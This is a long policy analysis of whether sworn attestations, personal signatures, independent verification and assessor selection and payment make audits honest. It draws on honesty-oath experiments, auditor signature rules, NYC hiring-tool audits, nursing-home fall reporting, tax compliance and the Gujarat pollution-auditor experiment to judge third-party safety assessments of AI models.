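False opinions are harder to prosecute than false figures. As the Department of Justice explains, the jury considers whether the speaker "does not believe his answer to be true", and an intention to mislead is not enough. Suppose the assessor reports the 52 successes correctly and adds that, in their professional judgement, the underlying rate is consistent with the 20% limit. Most statisticians would think this opinion a poor reading of the data, although the confidence interval reaches down to about 20%, but it isn't perjury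 if the assessor believes it. The prosecutor would need evidence that they didn't, such as a message in which they told a colleague that the model was plainly over the limit.

Vague terms are a second obstacle to prosecution, because a signer can claim to have understood "acceptable" or "internal controls" differently from the prosecutor. An oath is therefore most useful when it covers small facts, such as the number of attempts, the model version, the fee, and the requests for access that the developer refused. Readers can then use those facts to judge the signer's opinion.

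### Do people lie less after promising not to?

Few signers expect to be prosecuted, so the case for oaths depends largely on their effect on conscience. The largest experiment recruited 21,506 people in the US and UK for a game about taxes. Janis Zickfeld, a psychologist at Aarhus University, led the study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* describes the game. Players earned money by sorting items quickly, then reported their own income and could lie without penalty. The researchers deducted a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They tested 21 oaths against a control group of 953 people who took none.

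On average, the oaths raised the share of income that players declared from 82.3% to 86.2%. The wording made a large difference. In the control group, 31.3% of players were dishonest, compared with 18.5% of those who took the most effective oath, in which they promised honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Oaths that stated the rules, such as the study's ban on misreporting, were also effective. Oaths that appealed to the player's good character or to the trust of fellow citizens did not work. Eleven of the 21 oaths had no statistically significant effect.

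An oath had more effect when players took it just before reporting than when they took it before the sorting task. Some of the better versions worked better still when players retyped the oath instead of ticking a box. *Management summary*, from VSE, a business university in Prague, reports that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, so legislators who draft one by instinct could easily choose a version that has no effect.

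*Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) studied lies told to another person. A "sender" saw the roll of a die and told a "receiver" what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked a number, and both players' pay depended on whether that number matched the real roll. Each of 240 senders played four rounds with different payoffs. Before the game, the researchers invited half of the senders to sign an oath, swearing on their honour to tell the truth throughout, and 115 of those 120 signed. Half of all the senders read instructions that called a false message a lie, while the rest read neutral instructions. The table gives the percentage of messages that were false.

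| Effect if the receiver falls for the lie | Neutral wording, no oath | Neutral wording, oath | "Lie" wording, no oath | "Lie" wording, oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender gains 1, receiver loses 5 | 41.7% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 16.7% |
| Both gain 10 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| Sender loses 5, receiver gains 10 | 13.3% | 11.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Both lose 10 | 13.3% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| All rounds | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.4% | 17.1% |

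With neutral wording, the small drop in lying under oath could easily be chance (p = 0.63). When the instructions labelled lies as lies, the oath cut lying by a third (p = 0.008), and the number of senders who never lied rose from 14 out of 60 to 32 out of 60. However, in follow-up sessions where each sender made only one decision, the oath reduced lying even with neutral wording. Jacquemet and colleagues also found that, with neutral wording, senders who lied under oath took a median of 37 seconds to decide, compared with 31 seconds for those who lied without one, which suggests that they knew they were lying and hesitated before doing it.

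An assessor who leaves out an unwelcome batch of attempts will probably call this "excluding pilot runs". Neutral wording like this seems to weaken an oath, so a certificate could state that an unreported run makes the document false.

Other experiments found smaller effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that oaths reduced dishonesty by about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = −0.13) across seven preregistered studies. In one of the seven, the oath increased dishonesty, and earlier studies had often found no effect, especially in the field. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2020, *Who'll stop lying under oath?*) found that an oath in tax games reduced the number of people who hid part of their income but not the number of chronic liars. If assessors behave similarly, an oath might restrain a basically honest firm that is tempted to slightly distort one result,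 but would do little about a firm whose business is selling clean certificates.

### Signing at the top of the form

The evidence on signatures is weaker than that on oaths, partly because the best-known study was later discredited. In 2012 Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top, before entering any figures, instead of at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment in which 13,488 insurance customers reported their cars' mileage. Governments took up the idea because moving a signature box seemed to cost almost nothing.

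*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people in total, none of which found an effect of signing first. All five researchers behind the original paper took part. The closest repeat of the original paper's first experiment had 1,235 participants and an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations. It found an effect on reported performance of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with more than 1 in the original.

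They also found that the two groups of insurance customers already differed in mileage by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the new forms, which shouldn't happen if the company had assigned them at random. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside researchers published evidence that somebody had fabricated the mileage data. By then one local government had spent six months and $15,000 in labour trying to move its signature box.

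All this concerns where people sign. Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing, and there is little direct evidence on that. In a small comparison in *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a form over-reported their results, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. But in a dice game with 444 people, Kristal and colleagues found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing.

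### Auditors who sign in their own name

Company accounts offer a better comparison, because the signers are professionals who could lose their careers. Since 2009 the partner in charge of a British company audit has had to sign the report personally, where previously the firm's name was enough. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the change, and with similar companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe.

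Audit quality seemed to improve. The accounts contained fewer of the unexplained adjustments that researchers treat as a sign of manipulated profits, and auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees also rose significantly. A passage from the paper, reproduced in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, suggests that a more accountable partner may have the team do more work, which would explain both the apparent improvement and the higher fees. But partners may also have charged extra for the personal risk. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, found that the information available to British financial analysts also improved, partly because audits had improved.

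American firms have had to name the partner since 2017, but *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright, 2019) found little effect on audit quality. Chan Li worked on both the British and the American study, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain why the results differ.

Under the American rule, the audit firm enters the partner's name on a form that it files with the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and the partner doesn't sign anything new. If personally signing a conclusion makes partners more careful, the American rule doesn't provide that benefit.

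American auditors also already had more to fear. Hamilton (2009), summarising comments to the PCAOB on an earlier signature proposal, records the objection that US shareholders can bring class actions against auditors over a fall in the share price, while European governments were moving to limit auditors' liability. The PCAOB also inspects audit firms, so one more form may add little. The British rule created no new civil liability for the partner who signed, so any improvement presumably came from reputation or conscience.

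Timing could also be responsible. The British rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors everywhere were becoming more cautious. The comparison with foreign companies should remove some of this effect, but only if the crisis changed auditing in those countries as much.

A Dutch study casts some doubt on the British result. The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures before it began requiring them. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues compared Dutch audits from before and after the change, and also compared them with British audits. They detected no substantial change in quality. Dutch partners had to sign in person, so the difference between signing and being named can't be the whole explanation.

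American auditors already faced PCAOB inspections and shareholder lawsuits before 2017. AI assessors have no equivalent inspector and have faced few if any such lawsuits, so a personal signature could affect their work more. But a signature is a weak deterrent if nobody learns that the assessment was wrong. An audit partner's reputation suffers when an audited company unexpectedly goes bankrupt or has to correct its accounts, whereas AI has no routine event that exposes a bad assessment.

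### When the largest client is waiting

Suppose an assessor earns $2 million of its $5 million annual revenue from one developer. The developer wants to release a model on Monday, but the assessor has just measured it at 26% against a limit of 20%. The laboratory results may not carry over well to this situation.

The most obvious difference is the amount of money at stake. In the large replication by Kristal and colleagues, participants could earn at most about $40 on top of a $2 fee. In the die game, the selfish lie paid one unit on top of 20. An oath that can prevent lies for such small sums may fail when two-fifths of a firm's revenue is at risk, and none of these experiments tested stakes close to that size.

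The effect of an oath also depends on who gains from the lie. A false certificate would please both the assessor and the developer, so it resembles the round of the die game in which both players gained. Senders lied most in that round under every condition, and more than a third of their messages were false even with an oath and the explicit wording. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a similar pattern. An oath reduced false messages from 56% to 41%, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and it worked much better against selfish lies than against lies that benefited both sides. A false safety certificate would also be more harmful than the lies in the game, because the person who received those lies profited from them, while the public would bear the risk of a false certificate and has no say in the assessment.

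A real oath has some advantages over the laboratory oaths. Breaking a laboratory oath carried no penalty, whereas a false sworn attestation can lead to prison and end a career. These threats might well deter someone who would cheat for $40 in an anonymous game, provided they believed that someone would check.

Audit partners in Australia have had to put their names to audits since the 1970s, so audits there provide a rough test with real clients. CPA Practice Advisor reported in January 2017 on a study of going-concern opinions, in which an auditor publicly doubts that a company can stay in business. Where auditors relied heavily on fees from a network of connected clients, the probability of such an opinion was about 3.3%, compared with 7.3% otherwise. The gap doesn't prove that auditors went easy on those clients, who may have been healthier, but if they did, having a named partner didn't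 prevent it.

The best oath in Zickfeld's experiment reduced the share of cheats from 31.3% to 18.5%. If it worked equally well on assessors, about three-fifths of the dishonest reports would remain. The oath might do more good before the assessor signs it. An assessor who must personally swear that the tested version is the one the public will get has a reason to demand the developer's deployment records first. If the developer refuses, the assessor can strike out that statement, and a regulator who reads the certificate will see that the assessor was unwilling to swear to it.

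## How signed reports fare when few are checked

Striking out a statement alerts a regulator only if someone there reads the certificate, and a false statement will stand unless someone can compare it with another record. Researchers or government auditors have made that comparison, or tried to, in three older American regimes: New York City's audits of hiring software, nursing homes' records of residents' falls, and income tax returns.

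Signed reporting can fail because someone never files a required report, knowingly files a false one, or makes an honest mistake. The New York evidence is mostly about reports that were never filed, while the nursing-home evidence is about events missing from filed reports. Tax data cover both problems. None of the three sets of evidence cleanly separates dishonesty from error.

### Hiring audits in New York City

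New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains that the auditor can't be someone who helped develop or use the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but that the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

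The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb.

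Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scored 0.5 could comply fully by posting that figure, but posting it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer under other discrimination laws. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer might therefore rationally withhold a bad result even if it expected the city to catch it.

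Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors such as human judgement. Two employers can use identical software and reach different conclusions, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

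Their study provides the best early evidence. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In the final count, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice, but only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits the students had missed. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, which is a legal way to avoid an audit.

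Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were required to have an audit, so 18 out of 391 can't be read as a 5% compliance rate. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. Still, the low count shows how little an audit mandate may reveal when companies decide for themselves whether they have to report.

The posted audits looked very good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected falling below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios in two demographic categories before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Auditors have some commercial reason to describe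 the market as full of problems, so their word isn't conclusive. Still, selective posting would produce this pattern without requiring anyone to sign anything false. The same could happen in AI safety if developers can block unfavourable assessments, since the remaining certificates would make the whole industry look safer than it is.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered a larger set of 116 audits in 44 reports, covering the period up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable with nine in 386, because the two count different things and a single report typically contains dozens of ratios. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

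### What the posted audits could not rule out

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits lacked this information for well over half of the applicants. The law lets the auditor leave these people out of the calculation as long as the report gives the number left out.

Suppose an auditor knows the sex of 200 applicants. The tool selected 50 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much these applicants could change the ratio. If the tool selected *s* of the *a* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). For the women here, that is between 45/150 (30%) and 95/150 (about 63%). Dividing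 these rates by the men's 50% shows that the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the unknown applicants would then be women, and the ratio would be as low as 0.72 if the tool had rejected all 25. An auditor could therefore truthfully report 0.9 without having established that the tool met the four-fifths rule. These figures are worst cases, though, and don't show that the tools discriminated.

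Some audits barely examined the tool. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful analysis, and 16% of the reports used it. For at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. One auditor declared that tools "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

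It would be hard to prove many of these auditors wrong. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas.ai, describe related difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, including data reliability and the law's choice of metrics. Assessors of frontier models have even more freedom, so it would be even harder to tell a false report from an honest one that used an unusual method.

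### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. Complaints suit unpaid wage cases because workers know what they earned, but job applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone whether the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work when the law passed. She said it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue an "education-first approach".

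In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The near absence of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

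The department had also looked at the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could ask the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether a company might have broken the law.

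The 17 were potential violations, not court findings, and one company could account for several. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits, add that the 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had already published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted none, which may well be the larger problem. It does show that two public bodies can find one problem or 17 in the same published documents, depending on how carefully they read them.

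The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the violations the comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

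Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a much more aggressive department under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official. The city plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and in September 2026 Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 when discussing the department's new interest in harmful algorithms, but the cases it describes concern other matters, such as delivery workers' pay. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions under the law when they published in 2025.

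Frontier AI laws leave companies less room to decide that they aren't covered. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would use computing power, revenue and spending to define who needs an audit, and it would cover so few companies that a regulator should notice a missing report. The experience with the 32 posted audits is more worrying, because the Illinois audit reports will go to two state offices that don't specialise in AI. If those offices don't hire people who can judge a capability test, they could easily do worse than a consumer department did with ratios that anyone can calculate by division.

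### Falls that only the hospital recorded

Nursing homes that take part in Medicare and Medicaid must regularly assess each resident on a form called the Minimum Data Set. Under federal regulation 42 CFR 483.20, everyone who completes part of the form must sign to certify that their part is accurate. A person who willfully and knowingly certifies a material falsehood faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per assessment, and one who causes someone else to do so faces up to $5,000, before adjustments for inflation. Clinical disagreement doesn't count as a false statement.

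The government uses these forms to calculate how often each home's residents suffer falls with major injury, and publishes the rates on Care Compare, a website for people choosing a home. Homes may therefore have a reason not to report falls, as *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) notes. The report is by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG).

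When a resident breaks a hip, however, a hospital usually records the injury too. The hospital has to describe the injury in its bill to Medicare to get paid, and it gains nothing by protecting the home's rating. The inspector general's staff used these bills to identify serious falls, then looked for the same falls in the homes' signed assessments.

The *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) from LTCCC, a group that campaigns for better nursing home care, reports that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that occurred between July 2022 and June 2023, or nearly 18,400 out of 42,000. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, and was highest among for-profit homes, chain-owned homes, and large homes. According to slides on the study published by LTCCC (2026), an earlier comparison found that 55% of such falls among home health care patients were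 not accurately reported.

*Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) made a similar comparison for 2011 to 2015. It identified 150,828 serious falls in hospital bills, and 42.5% of them were missing from the homes' assessments. The methods differ, so the near-identical figures don't prove that nothing changed. But Medicare held both sets of records throughout, and the later study still found a gap of about the same size. An independent record can hardly deter underreporting if the signer has no reason to expect anyone to check the report against it.

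It is unclear how many of the missing falls were left out deliberately, because a home that wanted to look good would leave the same gap in the data as one with poor record-keeping. The higher rates of missing falls among for-profit homes and chains would fit a commercial motive. But homes were also less likely to report falls by short-stay residents, which may have a more innocent explanation. Some of these residents probably never return to the home after their hospital stay, so the staff who complete the form may not learn how bad the injury was.

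The person who signs a resident's assessment usually works for the home, so the closest parallel in AI is a developer's report about its own model, and the 43% figure can't be used to estimate how often outside assessors will omit bad results. A serious fall is also much easier to check than a dangerous capability, because it happens once, on a known date, and usually sends the resident to another institution. If an assessor records 52 successes as 32, there is no outside record like a hospital bill to check the certificate against. A capability that the assessor failed to draw out might leave no record anywhere until somebody used it.

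### The same oath on every line of a tax return

Tax returns come closest to isolating the effect of verification. Everyone who files a US income tax return signs all of it under penalty of perjury, but third parties report only some kinds of income to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which learns of the rest only from the taxpayer. The IRS's estimates for tax years 2014 to 2016 show how much people misreported income with and without third-party reports.

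| What the IRS learns from others | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, and the payer withholds tax | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| Substantial reports, no withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% |
| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' profits, rents, farm income | 55% |

The last column gives the net amount people misreported as a share of what they should have reported. The estimates come largely from detailed audits of a random sample of returns, plus an allowance for income the examiners missed. The IRS found almost the same lowest and highest rates for 2006, at 1% and 56%.

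The oath can't explain a difference of 54 percentage points, because the same oath covers every line of the return. Verification probably explains most of it, but the comparison isn't an experiment, so other differences could contribute. Employers withhold tax from wages, so employees would gain less by hiding them. Sole traders may differ from employees in their willingness to take risks. They probably also make more honest mistakes, because they have to add up hundreds of receipts and decide which expenses count, whereas an employee copies one number from a form. The IRS figures don't separate these mistakes from fraud.

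A Danish experiment supports the same reading. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011) worked with the tax authority to audit randomly chosen taxpayers from a sample of about 40,000. They found almost no evasion on income that third parties reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of this self-reported income. This suggests that at least some of the misreporting was deliberate, though the letters may also have led people who had misunderstood the rules to recheck their figures.

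People who don't file on time account for a fairly small part of the lost tax. The IRS projected a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022. It attributed $63 billion to people who didn't file on time, $539 billion to returns that understated the tax due, and $94 billion to tax that people reported but didn't pay on time. Employers' wage reports help the IRS notice when an employee hasn't filed. New York City has no equivalent list of employers that use hiring tools, which may be why missing reports are a much bigger part of the problem there.

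People can get around independent records by moving the falsehood to a line that nobody checks. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that its data showed more revenue than they had declared. The firms that amended their returns reported more revenue, but they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so they paid hardly any more tax.

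A safety certificate also mixes statements that outsiders could verify with statements they could not. A cloud company's bills could help confirm how much computing power a developer used for training, and a customer with enough access could compare the deployed model with the tested one. The claim that an assessor made a serious effort to draw out dangerous behaviour is harder to verify, like a sole trader's profit, because often only the assessor and the developer have the evidence. If regulators checked the number of attempts but not the scoring, an assessor who wanted to please the developer could report every attempt but define success more strictly, so that fewer attempts counted as successes. The certificate might then list all 400 attempts correctly and still give a success rate below 20%.

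Who keeps the second record also matters. If the assessor left out the less flattering of its two batches, the developer could expose the omission, because its servers would still have a log of all 400 attempts. But the developer benefits from the omission, so it has no reason to speak up. An employer, by contrast, normally reports wages to deduct them from its taxable profit. Even a cloud company may not be neutral, since Amazon and Google both supply computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it.

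New York City's consumer department has combined sworn statements with records from people who have opposing interests, though not for hiring tools. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle claims that it had underpaid workers. Mondaq's *Landmark DoorDash Settlement Confirms NYC DCWP’s Aggressive Enforcement Posture* (2026) reports that DoorDash's internal compliance monitor must give the city annual sworn statements that the company is meeting each requirement. The company must also submit detailed data every month until at least September 2029. WilmerHale adds that workers will be able to send information about their trips directly to the department. An underpaid worker has good reason to contradict a false statement and knows enough to do it. The arrangement is too new to have produced results, and it would be hard to copy for AI safety tests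 because users can report only what a model did for them and don't know what it did for the assessor.

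## How choosing and paying the assessor shapes the findings

An assessor who works for an AI developer has little reason to contradict it, because the developer chooses the assessor, pays the fee and can pick someone else next year. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Toffel, 2017) describes this problem across many industries. For-profit monitors have reason to play down their findings to keep clients or sell them other services.

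When developers choose their assessors, findings can skew low even if nobody lies or asks for a false result, so a ban on lying wouldn't prevent this skew. Suppose three assessors test the same model with different but defensible methods, and measure success rates of 26%, 21% and 14%. The developer's limit is 20%, so it rehires the third, perhaps sincerely believing that assessor's method is the best. If other developers choose the same way, the first two assessors lose work until they close or switch to methods that produce lower rates. After a few years, most certificates come from assessors who tend to find little.

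### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

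Plants hired and paid their own auditors, under existing rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Still, the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

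The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them into a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the auditor it got.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Repeats like these are called back-checks.
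- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know about these visits, so the results show how accurate ordinary audits were.

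Auditors' reports under the old system were very inaccurate. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, even when a proper measurement would have made the plant look cleaner.

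Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate them. For airborne particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reform. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the result.

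Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. The size of the average fall also depends on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

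### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't fully show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed, because the plants in the reformed system got all three together. The sample was too small to test each one separately.

The accuracy bonus began a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at that point by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for existing trends, while the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Auditors had previously had no reason to expect back-checks at plants under the old system, but they reported more accurately at those plants after a recent back-check at one of their client plants.

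Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the reform would work well alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Plants could still look for a lenient auditor if audits were back-checked but auditors weren't assigned. Assigned auditors would also need a decent fee to afford the measurements, but if they could set that fee themselves after assignment, they could threaten a plant with a bad report. These economic arguments are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them.

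The basic incentive carries over to AI, but the size of the effect may not. Pollution auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures to measure the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. Two honest AI assessors can differ widely on the same model, which makes accuracy harder to reward. The researchers supplied the money in the central fund, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would accept a levy. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

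### Fixed prices and lenient garages

New York State fixes the price of vehicle emissions tests but lets drivers choose who does them. Private garages do the tests and charge about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. They can earn much more from later repairs, so they have good reason to keep the driver happy. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

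They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and compared pass rates with the number of rivals within 0.2 miles. After allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each extra rival raised the pass rate by just under a tenth of a percentage point. Since about 93% of cars passed anyway, this amounts to roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival seemed to have about three times this average effect.

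Bennett and colleagues didn't see anyone cheat, and garages in busy areas could differ in other ways. But garages that tested only their own fleets, such as utilities and city governments, didn't pass more cars when they had more neighbours. The effect of nearby rivals on pass rates was strong for cars from before the 2001 model year, which are easier to pass by erasing stored fault codes, and almost absent for newer cars. Garages in their first year, which couldn't attract customers with low prices as new businesses normally do, responded to rivals several times as strongly as established ones.

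State inspectors also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, including at least one at every garage. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the distribution of vehicle emissions results drops sharply at the legal threshold, a pattern similar to the one in Gujarat. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing immediately passed.

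The New York results are a warning for any scheme that licenses many AI assessors and relies on competition to improve them. The comparison is limited because a driver gains nothing from a strict tester, whereas a developer may want a strict assessor to convince hospitals or insurers. Competition could then reward strictness, but only if those hospitals and insurers can tell strict assessors from lenient ones, and most see only a short summary.

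### Who pays the factory auditor

Clothing brands and other large buyers use audits to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the buyer or the supplier may pay. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied how these audits vary. In a later summary of that study, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) report that, across nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid.

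Auditors also recorded fewer violations when the team had visited the factory before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), auditors with more audit-specific training found more violations, but those with higher educational credentials did not find significantly more. By analogy, a doctorate in machine learning may be weak evidence that someone can investigate a developer that would prefer a favorable report.

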